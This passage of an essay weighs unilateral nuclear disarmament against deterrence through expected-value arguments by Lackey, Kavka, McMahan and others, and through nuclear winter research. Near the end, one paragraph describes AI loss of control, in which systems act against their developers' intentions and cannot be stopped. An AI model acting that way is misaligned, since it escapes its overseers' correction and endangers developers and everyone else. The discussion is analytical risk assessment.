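Under minimax, a state picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of deterrence is an all-out war that destroys both countries. The worst outcome of disarmament is an attack on the United States alone, which kills fewer people, so minimax favors disarmament. It would do so even if disarming made a Soviet attack certain and the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, objected to choosing by extreme cases because this ignores how likely they are.

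The dominance argument for disarming alone assumes that the American choice does not affect whether the Soviet Union attacks. A policy is dominant if it does at least as well as the others whatever the rival does, and better in at least one case. If the Soviet Union attacks, American retaliation only adds to the dead. If it does not attack, a disarmed United States saves money and cannot start a nuclear war by accident. Disarmament therefore appears to be dominant, but the Soviet decision may depend on the American one, as the theory of deterrence holds. By the same reasoning, a student should never revise for an exam, because revising takes up her evenings whether she passes or fails. This ignores the fact that revising makes her more likely to pass.

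Under the disaster avoidance principle, a state picks the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. Lackey thought disarming would lower this chance, but Kavka, who had devised the principle, thought disarming would raise it.

Only expected value accounts for both how bad each disaster would be and how likely it is, and Lackey's best-known argument depends on it.

### Fifteen to one

Lackey reached his figure of at least fifteen times as many deaths by comparing a two-sided nuclear war, the most likely kind under deterrence, with a one-sided attack, the most likely kind after American disarmament. A gap that large is plausible. In a two-sided war, each government has a reason to destroy the other's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts, which takes many warheads, and both populations die. A disarmed country has no silos to hit. An enemy that wanted its surrender could, without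 risking retaliation, destroy one or two cities and threaten more, as the United States did to Japan in 1945.

The rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of a two-sided war under deterrence, *q* the probability of a one-sided attack after disarmament, and *N* the number of people the one-sided attack would kill. Then:

- expected deaths under deterrence = *p* × 15*N*
- expected deaths after disarmament = *q* × *N*

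Deterrence is better only if *q* is greater than 15*p*, that is, if disarming makes an attack more than fifteen times as likely as war would be under deterrence. *N* cancels out, so the two death tolls affect the result only through their ratio.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, a two-sided war would kill 150 million, and deterrence carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war over some period. Expected deaths under deterrence are then 750,000. If disarming brings a 3 per cent chance of attack, expected deaths are 300,000, and disarmament is better even though it makes a nuclear attack six times as likely. If disarming brings a 10 per cent chance of attack, 20 times the chance of war under deterrence, expected deaths are 1 million, and deterrence is better. The two policies tie when disarming brings a 7.5 per cent chance of attack.

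Lackey could therefore grant that a disarmed country runs a greater risk of attack, as long as the risk is no more than fifteen times greater. Nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, would raise that limit by killing people in countries where no missile landed.

Lackey allowed that deterrence could sometimes pass the test. In his review of Kenny, he imagined a nation that could cut the chance of a nuclear attack on itself from 90 per cent to 10 per cent by building a Retaliation Machine, which would be certain to strike back. He stipulated that the nation has no other way to achieve this, that it will never strike first, and that using the machine would not kill many more people than an attack on an undefended nation. Many people, he wrote, would think it permissible to build the machine. The stipulation about lives is essential because if using the machine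 would kill fifteen times as many people as an unanswered attack, a 10 per cent chance of that is worse than a 90 per cent chance of the attack, and the machine would fail the test.

### Hardin's missing option

Two critics replied in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the journal that had published Lackey's paper. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament* (1983), objected that Lackey had left out the best policy, mutual disarmament. If both superpowers disarm, neither a two-sided nuclear war nor a one-sided nuclear attack is possible. Disarming alone also wastes the bargaining power that the British multilateralists wanted to keep. On this view, Lackey had shown at most that disarming alone is better than carrying on as before, whereas a utilitarian should seek the best policy available.

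Lackey stood by his conclusion in a reply the same year, *Disarmament Revisited*. His case does not require unilateral disarmament to be better than mutual disarmament, because Washington could not choose mutual disarmament by itself. It could keep its weapons and negotiate, but it would run the risks of deterrence during the talks, and afterwards if they failed. In the invented example with a 3 per cent chance of attack, negotiating would need more than a 60 per cent chance of prompt and complete success to be better than disarming alone. Forty years of talks had not come close to such success. But if the chance of attack were 7 per cent, even a one-in-ten chance of success would be enough.

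Hardin also pointed to the effects on other states, which a calculation covering only the two superpowers leaves out. West Germany and Japan had gone without nuclear weapons partly because America protected them, and might build their own if it disarmed. Britain, France and China would still have theirs. A two-sided nuclear war would therefore still be possible, but between different countries. If disarming left a 0.3 per cent chance of such a war, and it killed as many people as the war between the superpowers, that risk alone would add 450,000 expected deaths to the 300,000 and eliminate the advantage of disarming.

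Lackey's side could answer that American disarmament might discourage other states from acquiring the bomb. McMahan (1986) made this case in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, arguing that the superpowers' reliance on nuclear weapons shows others their value and frightens them into building their own. In his account, fear of the United States and the Soviet Union led China to build its arsenal, fear of China at least partly motivated India's programme, and fear of India was driving Pakistan's. This history supports his claim about fear better than his claim that the superpowers set an example. But a West German government that had just lost American protection would have had more to fear from Moscow.

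### Blackmail and domination

Kavka replied to Lackey in *Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983). He objected that counting only deaths would miss the harm done if a disarmed America gave in to a Soviet threat, since nobody would die. He thought a utilitarian also had to count nuclear blackmail, and the Soviet domination it might bring, among the harms of disarming.

In the example that favoured disarmament, disarming led to 450,000 fewer expected deaths. Suppose that it also raises the chance of Soviet domination by 10 percentage points. Deterrence is then the better policy if domination is worse than 4.5 million deaths. If the chance rises by 30 points, the threshold falls to 1.5 million. Stalin's rule had killed more people than that in the Soviet Union alone, though the Soviet Union of the 1980s was far less murderous.

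McMahan had the most detailed answer, and he built domination into his argument from the start. In a shortened form it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, both for people now living and for future generations.
2. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within, say, thirty years.
3. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on other defences, nuclear war would become less likely. Domination would become more likely, but not by a significantly larger amount.
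4. The other bad effects of this change would not be enough to outweigh the benefit.
5. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, as long as it does not make a much less bad outcome more likely by a significantly larger amount or have other effects that cancel the gain.
6. Therefore unilateral disarmament is better than the present policy of deterrence.

In support of premise 1, McMahan argued that most people in Soviet-dominated countries found their lives worth living, and that most people in the West would too under Soviet domination. Some people might prefer death, but he answered that they would still be free to choose it, whereas nuclear war would kill everyone else as well. A war would also fail to save the freedoms that deterrence was meant to protect, because any government that emerged afterward would probably be authoritarian.

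The dispute with Kavka is mostly about premise 3. McMahan conceded that disarming would undoubtedly make blackmail and domination more likely, and that one could only speculate about how much. He gave several reasons to think the increase would be small. Soviet threats would almost certainly drive the United States to rearm and might frighten other countries into arming against Moscow. Even if blackmail succeeded, the Soviets would have to control a vast country united in hostility to Soviet communism. He could have added some weak evidence from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power and could not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. The evidence is weak as a test of what a determined blackmailer could do because America had few bombs in those years and did not openly threaten to use them.

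McMahan also classified outcomes differently from Lackey. He used "nuclear war" only for widespread destruction, so he counted a Soviet strike on one or two American cities among the harms of domination. This definition let him say that disarming clearly makes nuclear war less likely, even if it makes the destruction of a city more likely. The definition is legitimate as long as the expected-value calculation still includes the destruction of a city, and McMahan's does.

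The main worry for premise 4 was a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. McMahan replied that an army can deter an invasion by being able to defeat it. NATO's European members alone had a substantially larger combined economy than the whole Warsaw Pact, so he thought they could afford the necessary forces with American help. Their voters might not have been willing to pay for them.

His most important concession, about premise 2, is that if the chance of nuclear war under deterrence is already very low, say 0.5 per cent, disarming can reduce it by half a percentage point at most, while the chance of domination has far more room to rise. Critics of deterrence therefore had to show that it was dangerous, and McMahan gave five reasons for thinking so: weapons suited to a first strike, a race for new technology, false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the hatred that governments stirred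 up to justify their arsenals. These are reasons to believe that the risk exists, but they are not enough to establish whether it is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

Lackey held that a state must be nearly certain of success before it relies on a threat as terrible as nuclear retaliation. In his 1987 book, Kavka replied that the acceptable risk also depends on how grave an offence the threat prevents. If domination is bad enough, the state may not need to be nearly certain.

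### Choosing without probabilities

Kavka's more basic doubt was whether anyone had probabilities reliable enough to calculate expected values. He distinguished two situations in which utilitarian considerations might be weighty enough to override others. In one, a person can calculate expected utilities and finds a huge difference between the options. In the other, she cannot calculate them but knows that some possible outcomes are enormously worse than others. He thought the nuclear powers were in the second situation. They might be able to say that one disaster was worse or more likely than another, but not by how much. Kavka called this two-dimensional uncertainty because it affects both the values of the outcomes and their probabilities.

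Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle for such cases. Under this principle, a rational chooser who faces potential disasters and can only rank them should minimise the probability that any of them occurs. He took the relevant disasters to be nuclear war and Soviet domination. He judged war under deterrence less likely than domination after disarmament, and concluded that deterrence was the better policy even though it risked the worse disaster.

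Disaster avoidance can give the opposite advice to expected value. Suppose the chance of war is 0.5 per cent under deterrence and the chance of an attack is 3 per cent after disarmament. Disaster avoidance favours deterrence, because 0.5 is less than 3. Lackey's rule gives the war fifteen times the weight of the attack, because the war would kill 150 million people and the attack 10 million. It favours disarmament, since 3 is less than 7.5 (fifteen times 0.5). Leaving domination aside, the two rules disagree whenever an attack after disarmament is between 1 and 15 times as likely as war under deterrence. Disaster avoidance counts the war and the attack as one disaster each. This is reasonable if neither is vastly worse than the other, since a person who would be ruined either way may as well maximise her chance of escaping ruin, but it is much less reasonable if the war might end human history.

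McMahan found a gap in Kavka's argument even on its own terms. Nuclear war and Soviet domination are both possible under either policy, so the total risk of each policy is the chance of war plus the chance of domination. Kavka had compared only the larger part of each total. For his conclusion to follow, he also needed to assume that nuclear war after disarmament would be at least as likely as Soviet domination under deterrence. McMahan thought this could easily be false, because a disarmed America would be very unlikely to get into a nuclear war, and hawks themselves kept warning that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let Moscow coerce the country into surrender.

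Suppose, again using invented figures, that the chance of war is 2 per cent under deterrence and 0.5 per cent after disarmament, while the chance of domination is 3 per cent under deterrence and 4 per cent after disarmament. If the disasters do not overlap, the total risk is 5 per cent under deterrence and 4.5 per cent after disarmament, so disarmament is better. If the chance of domination after disarmament is instead 8 per cent, the total after disarmament is 8.5 per cent and deterrence is better, even though the ranking of the four risks is the same. Kavka designed the principle for people who know only such rankings, but they cannot tell from this one which policy the principle favours.

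In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin drew a different lesson from the lack of probabilities. American strategists had come to treat living with uncertainty as a mark of maturity. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, for instance, advised people to keep reducing the likelihood of war even though they could never remove the possibility. Goodin agreed that people should not look for certainty where there is none, but thought the strategists were giving it up where they could reasonably have had it. He argued that if nobody can estimate how likely deterrence is to fail, it is better to ask what a policy makes possible or impossible. A state that gives up its nuclear weapons makes it impossible for itself to fight a two-sided nuclear war, which remains possible, however unlikely, as long as it keeps them.

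Goodin's approach avoids having to guess whether the risk is 1 or 5 per cent, but it is close to minimax and shares some of its weaknesses. Deterrence offers certainties too, because no attacker can be sure of escaping retaliation after destroying a country that has missile submarines at sea. Anyone who prefers the certainty that disarmament offers must already think that a two-sided war is the outcome most worth ruling out. That certainty is also incomplete, since a country that dismantles its bombs still knows how to build them. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, argues that nuclear states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict, and that a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. McMahan was counting on this same ability to rearm to discourage blackmail, but disarmament that is reversible enough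 to deter Moscow cannot make nuclear war impossible.

### The numbers nobody had

Lackey's final step rested on a judgement. He did not believe nuclear war was fifteen times less likely under deterrence than after unilateral disarmament, so he concluded that deterrence failed the utilitarian test. Unlike Kenny, he thought critics of deterrence could argue for such judgements, but good evidence for them was very hard to find.

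By 1985 two nuclear-armed superpowers had faced each other for 36 years without a nuclear war, and this was the obvious evidence about the risk. Their chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 48 per cent if the annual risk had been 2 per cent, and about 96 per cent if it had been 0.1 per cent. The peace therefore favoured the lower figure by only two to one, although the higher risk is twenty times as large. Rendall, citing Goodin, asks whether the chance of war over the past half-century was 40 per cent or merely 15, and says that we have no way to tell.

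Experts were no closer to agreement. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a "statistical fact" that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. In 1990 Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, wrote that the chance of war between nuclear states "approaches zero". President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

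Even the near misses do not settle the value of *p*. Weiner (2023) describes two ways to read them. In the more comfortable reading, accidents and misunderstandings are exceptions, and deterrence tends to fail safe because calmer decision-makers prevail and technical safeguards work. In the other, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has defended, the world survived the near misses by luck. The same false alarm can therefore lead one analyst to lower the estimate of *p* and another to raise it.

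Engineers estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by working out how each part of a system might fail and combining the probabilities. They do this for nuclear reactors, where a cooling pump usually either works or does not. Hellman explains that this is harder for nuclear deterrence because crises come in every degree of severity, it is often difficult to say which of two was more dangerous, and much depends on how people behave. The method has given very different answers even for machines. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. An error far smaller than that thousandfold difference would reverse Lackey's result.

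The chance of an attack on a disarmed America, *q*, was even harder to estimate, because no superpower had ever disarmed. The bombing of Japan is evidence for Kavka. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan, both without using nuclear weapons, which is evidence for Lackey, though neither opponent was as valuable a target as the United States. Estimating *q* also required deciding what Soviet leaders wanted, and the two sides' views on that had barely changed since the 1950s. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that opponents of deterrence saw those leaders as basically paranoid and not expansionist, in which case an America without missiles would have frightened them less.

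The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Rendall considers 1 per cent a year a reasonable guess for the risk during the Cold War, and calculates that this adds up to more than 50 per cent over 69 years. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of war is 0.1 per cent under deterrence, and the yearly chance of an attack is 2 per cent after disarmament. Over one year, an attack is 20 times as likely as a war, and deterrence is better. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is about 10 per cent and the chance of at least one attack is about 87 per cent. An attack is then only about 9 times as likely, and disarmament is better, provided that an attack would happen only once. If a disarmed country might suffer repeated attacks, deterrence is still better.

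Yearly risks can also change over time. The physicist Richard Garwin noted that if a risk of 1 per cent a year falls by a fifth every year, the total risk for all time is under 5 per cent. Rendall thinks this is far too optimistic. He argues that people alive now get most of the benefit of nuclear peace, while those alive when it breaks down, and everyone born afterwards, will suffer the consequences. Two governments could therefore agree on every yearly probability and still choose different policies if one plans for the next thirty years and the other for the next three hundred.

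## Nuclear winter and catastrophes that fall on the user

Lackey published his death ratio in 1982, when most strategists assumed that a one-sided nuclear attack would do nearly all its harm in the country attacked. A year later, five scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's. This hypothesis, nuclear winter, changed several premises in the dispute over unilateral disarmament, and the changes did not all favour the same side.

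### From burning cities to failed harvests

The hypothesis is a chain of physical steps:

1. *Fire.* The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking things like gas lines. In a dense city with little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in air from every side and burns everything inside it.
2. *Soot.* Burning cities give off black, oily smoke. A firestorm's rising column can carry some of it very high, and sunlight then warms the dark particles and lifts them further.
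3. *The stratosphere.* Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere. The stratosphere lies above the weather, so soot that gets there can stay for years and spread around the globe.
4. *Less sunlight.* The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground below becomes darker and colder, and less rain falls.
5. *Failed harvests.* Crops freeze or ripen too late. Countries that import grain go hungry even if their own weather is tolerable.

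Scientists have observed parts of this chain. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. After the Tambora volcano erupted in 1815, the world cooled by only about 1°C, but hard frosts made 1816 the "year without a summer" in Europe and America. Atmospheric nuclear tests caused no such cooling because they took place over many years, in deserts and on coral atolls with little to burn.

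Turco, Toon, Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who became known by their initials as TTAPS, modelled a range of possible wars in *Nuclear winter* (1983). In many of the wars that used several thousand megatons of explosive, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Carl Sagan (1983) drew attention to a much smaller case, in which a thousand warheads on the centres of 100 cities also caused severe cooling, with less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals. How much of the cities burned mattered more than the size of the bombs. He therefore proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause a climatic catastrophe. The superpowers had nearly 50,000 warheads of all kinds, and he wanted them to cut their strategic forces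 by more than 90 per cent.

The TTAPS model was crude because it tracked smoke only vertically and left out the oceans, which hold heat. Ossoff (2016) recounts that Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model with oceans and found milder cooling, a "nuclear fall" that would be apocalyptic only in the very worst case. Carl Sagan had expected a moderation of about 30 per cent. But crops are sensitive to much smaller temperature changes than people are. By Sagan's figures, a drop of 12 to 15°C would eliminate American wheat and maize, and a drop of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

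### How many people might starve

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when several scientists began to study a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after six possible wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and the larger countries of Western Europe.

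| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by the end of year two (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest war, the world's main crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, they yield about 90 per cent fewer calories after three or four years. Famine kills far more people than the bombs do in every scenario.

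The last column depends heavily on what survivors do. The researchers assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if all countries shared it evenly, wasted none and ate everything they now feed to animals. Governments whose own harvests were failing would be unlikely to manage this.

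### What remains disputed

Most of the disagreement is about the first two steps. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but studies conflict over whether that much soot would get there. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) notes that scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a regional war would have negligible effects. According to a commenter on the forum post *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Los Alamos team thought firestorms were highly unlikely to form, however much fuel a city contained, but looked only at smaller, fission-sized weapons. A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, studied what would happen if firestorms formed but did not estimate how likely they were.

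Ross points out that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it. He is more suspicious of the laboratories because they benefit from an ambitious nuclear policy. But many of the university scientists hoped their findings would discourage such a policy, so the scientists' motives are a poor guide to which side is right.

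The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the newest official assessment, did not settle the matter. Congress requested the report, which came out in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It proposed that researchers study wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single explosion, since many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. It also thought a state at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Uncertainty grows at every step of the causal chain, and the committee found it greatest for the fires and for how people would react.

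The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. The panel will report in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, and its report will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel's chair, Ana María Cetto Kramis, described its work at a meeting covered in Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

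A moral argument can use the nuclear winter hypothesis even if it is unproven. If the Rutgers estimate for a 500-warhead war has a one-in-four chance of being right, and there would otherwise be no famine, expected famine deaths are about 630 million, nearly four times the deaths from the bombs. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can mostly ignore famine.

### An attack that punishes the attacker

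Carl Sagan thought that nuclear winter would deter a first strike even if the victim "does not lift a finger to retaliate". The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, along with bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all, and many of the targets were close to cities or forests. An attack of that size would be around or above Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter. The wind might take ten days to carry the cold to the attacker's own country. Scientists now call this self-assured destruction. An AI developer whose own model endangers it is in a somewhat similar position.

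This should comfort a state thinking of disarming alone, because it can be safe from a massive attack without being able to retaliate. But the attacker has to know about the danger and believe in it, and the US Defense Department refused to count on that. In a 1985 report to Congress, which Scouras and colleagues quote, the department strongly disagreed with people who thought fear of the climate effects would restrain Moscow. It said that Soviet scientists had only repeated American analysis and that their government had used it for propaganda, so nobody could tell what Soviet leaders believed. The present dispute among American scientists gives a leader who wants to strike first a respectable reason to discount the danger.

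The harm to the attacker also depends on where it is. In the Rutgers team's scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, India and Pakistan fight the war but lose less than 10 per cent of their calories from crops and fish to the change in climate. Nuclear states in colder latitudes, such as Russia, China and the United States, lose between 30 and 86 per cent. Self-deterrence is therefore weak in one of the places where nuclear war seems most likely.

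The main difficulty is that a disarmed state has little reason to fear a massive attack, because it has no missiles to destroy. The Soviet Union might have attacked to stop the United States from rearming, but McMahan noted that it would have had to destroy all the many American nuclear reactors and would have spread fallout across the globe. Blackmail takes far fewer warheads, and Carl Sagan accepted that an attacker could destroy 10 or 20 cities without crossing his threshold for nuclear winter. The Rutgers figures suggest that the harm increases gradually more than it begins at a threshold, since even 100 small warheads reduce harvests, but one burning city would barely affect the attacker's food. The prospect of nuclear winter would therefore do almost nothing to deter the blackmail that worried Kavka.

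States could also try to get around the danger. Carl Sagan expected calls for small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. Several thousand of them might destroy an enemy's silos without causing a nuclear winter, which would make a first strike tempting again. He also imagined a state moving its missiles into cities and forests, so that any attack on them would ruin the climate.

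### Retaliation against everybody

Nuclear winter also makes retaliation harder to justify. Carl Sagan named India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as countries that could collapse even if no bombs landed on them. In the Rutgers estimate for a 500-warhead war, about fifteen people go without food for every person the bombs kill, and the shortages are worst in northern countries that took no part. Even strikes aimed only at military targets, as Scott Sagan recommends, could violate the rule of proportionality if they burned enough urban area.

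These distant victims are not quite hostages in Ramsey's sense, because a threat against Moscow depends on endangering people in Moscow but would work just as well if Brazil were safe. The famine therefore mainly strengthens Lackey's complaint about imposing risks on people who have not accepted them, and adds little to the complaint about using innocent people. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, the largest group of whom would be future generations. He concludes that continued reliance on large arsenals is ethically indefensible.

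Nuclear winter also makes a threat of massive retaliation less believable. In the older theory, a state that had already suffered an all-out attack gained nothing by firing back. With nuclear winter, firing back would also harm its own surviving citizens by putting more soot above them. The threat is even less believable as a response to a smaller attack. A massive nuclear reply to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe could have ruined Western harvests even if the Soviets had launched no nuclear missiles, so Soviet leaders might reasonably have doubted that NATO would carry it out.

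A defender of deterrence can answer that an enemy need only fear some retaliation, and that a few dozen warheads would be terrible enough while doing much less to the climate. This is a good argument, but only for a small arsenal. The Defense Department concluded the opposite, that the prospect of a worse war made deterrence more necessary. Both conclusions fit the science, which describes the effects of a war but doesn't show which policy would prevent one.

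### What happens to the ratio

The earlier example of Lackey's ratio used invented figures of 150 million deaths in a two-sided war and 10 million in a one-sided attack. If a large nuclear war also starves 2 billion people, the ratio depends on whether the one-sided attack is large enough to cause the same famine.

- If it is, the two-sided war kills 2,150 million people and the one-sided attack 2,010 million. The ratio falls from 15 to about 1.07, and disarming is worse if it makes an attack even 10 per cent more likely than war was before.
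- If only the two-sided war causes famine, the ratio rises to 2,150 divided by 10, or 215. Disarming is then better even if it makes an attack 200 times as likely.

An attack on a disarmed country might or might not be large enough to cause the famine. With these figures, the ratio stays at 15 if one in fifteen such attacks would be large enough to cause it. Nuclear winter weakens Lackey's case if the share is larger and strengthens it if the share is smaller. Nobody has evidence for a precise figure, but a share well below one in fifteen seems plausible, because an attacker has few targets in a disarmed country and would starve its own people by burning too many cities.

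Self-deterrence changes the probabilities as well as the death tolls. It makes a massive attack on a disarmed country less likely, which favours disarming. It also makes a deliberate first strike on an armed country less likely, which favours deterrence. Carl Sagan mainly had this second case in mind. Self-deterrence probably removes a smaller share of the risk of deterrence than of the risk of a massive attack after disarmament. Fear of famine can restrain a leader who is choosing whether to start a war, but it does much less to stop one who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are already on their way, and such false alarms are a danger mostly between two armed states.

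### McMahan's argument from future generations

These sums count only people now alive. McMahan thought this left out the most important reason to avoid nuclear war. His premise that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination covered future generations as well as the living, and he spent most of his effort on that part of it, which he defended as follows:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to bring a person into existence whose life would be worse than no life at all.
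2. The best explanation is that doing so harms that person.
3. If being brought into a miserable life is a harm, being brought into a life worth living is a benefit.
4. There is a moral reason to benefit people as well as a reason not to harm them.
5. Therefore there is a moral reason to bring people into existence if their lives would be worth living.
6. Human extinction would prevent an enormous number of such lives, while Soviet domination would not.
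7. Therefore it matters far more that future generations exist than that they are free from Soviet domination.

One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. The journalist David Watt wrote in 1983 that if the risks of deterrence are worth taking for ourselves, we need not shrink from taking them for our descendants. McMahan replied with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it, and nobody could complain that it had made them worse off. If only the interests of particular people counted, it would therefore be nearly as hard to condemn domination on behalf of the distant future as to condemn extinction. Anyone who objects to domination on behalf of those future people is already judging from a more impersonal point of view, from which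 extinction is surely worse.

Many philosophers reject step 5. They accept an asymmetry, on which it is wrong to create a miserable person but there is no matching reason to create a happy one. McMahan's own example of settling a second planet shows why. Doing so might double the number of future people, but failing to do so seems much less bad than letting humanity die out, though each would prevent the same number of lives. He answered that extinction would also end the development of human culture, and that expecting it would rob many present activities of their meaning. That answer is plausible, but it rests much of the argument on these other harms. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends the asymmetry against McMahan's more recent arguments, including one about populating a distant planet.

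It is also doubtful that nuclear war would cause extinction. Most scientists thought it would not when McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, though he later added a note that the nuclear winter findings had strengthened his case. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war threatens a global catastrophe but not human extinction. Even in the largest war in the Rutgers study, Australia and New Zealand keep much more of their food than most countries do. A weaker form of McMahan's premise still holds, because a large war would mean fewer future people and worse lives for them.

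### Testing the principle

McMahan's conclusion also depends on his principle that cutting the chance of a very bad outcome is worth a similar rise in the chance of a much less bad one. This principle is more cautious than maximising expected value. Suppose that disarming lowers the chance of war by *a* and raises the chance of domination by *b*, and that war is *k* times as bad as domination. Disarming then has the higher expected value whenever *b* is less than *k* times *a*. If war is ten times as bad and its chance falls by 2 percentage points, disarming is better as long as the chance of domination rises by less than 20 points. McMahan's principle allows a rise of only about 2 points. Counting future generations therefore hardly matters to the principle as he stated it, because it requires only that war be moderately worse than domination. It does matter if Kavka was right that disarming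 would make domination much more likely, because counting future generations can make *k* very large.

McMahan reported a difficult case, suggested by Robert McKim, in which domination is almost certain after disarmament. For example, deterrence might bring a 60 per cent chance of war and a 30 per cent chance of domination, while disarming would bring a 2 per cent chance of war and a 95 per cent chance of domination. The principle favours disarming, since it lowers the chance of war by 58 points while raising the chance of domination by 65. But disarming also cuts the chance of escaping both from 10 per cent to 3, and McMahan admitted that someone might rationally prefer the larger chance. If the war could end in extinction, though, that person would be risking everybody's future to improve the chance of escaping both by 7 points.

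The principle is harder to defend when the very bad outcome is extremely unlikely. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species. If each of them counts as much as a living person, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth 5 billion lives, more than the population of the world in 1983. A policy could then be right even if it were certain to kill nearly everyone alive, so long as enough people survived to start again. McMahan can avoid this conclusion, because he held that the reason to create people may be fairly weak and that the quality of lives matters separately from their number. But weakening the reason to create people also weakens the support it gives to disarming.

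Because the stakes are so large, a small mistake about which policy is safer could also reverse the argument's conclusion. If American disarmament led West Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons, as Hardin feared, it might make extinction more likely, and concern for future generations would then be a reason not to disarm. McMahan also assumed that Soviet domination would not last forever. But a world government with no rivals might last a very long time, and its victims would then include the future generations he wanted to protect.

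McMahan claimed to have shown only that disarmament was better than deterrence as practised in the 1980s. He allowed that a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both. The possibility of nuclear winter supports a minimal deterrent more than it supports complete disarmament. Cutting an arsenal from many thousands of warheads to a few hundred removes most of whatever chance of extinction there is, and a blackmailer would still have to fear retaliation.

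## A weapon aimed at a rival and a hazard shared by everyone

A large nuclear attack would endanger the attacker too, by causing nuclear winter, but someone would first have to decide to launch it. An advanced AI system could endanger its builder without anyone deciding to attack. The two technologies differ greatly in whom they harm if they work as intended and whom they harm if they fail.

A nuclear warhead is meant to deter a rival or, if used, to harm it. If the warhead malfunctions, it may harm its owner instead. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. A war started by a false alarm would be far worse and would kill people on both sides, so a nuclear arsenal is partly a danger to everyone. But the risk of such a war comes from two armed states facing each other,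 and a state with no armed rival would face little of it.

An AI model that works as intended may harm nobody, or it may be used as a weapon, for example to break into a rival's computers on a government's orders. The worst failure is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and cannot be stopped. The developer could be among the first victims, because the system starts out on the developer's machines. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a public cost and contrasts it with nuclear weapons, because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. It is a shared hazard, meaning a danger to everyone, no matter who creates it.

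### When a rival's refusal is a reason to build

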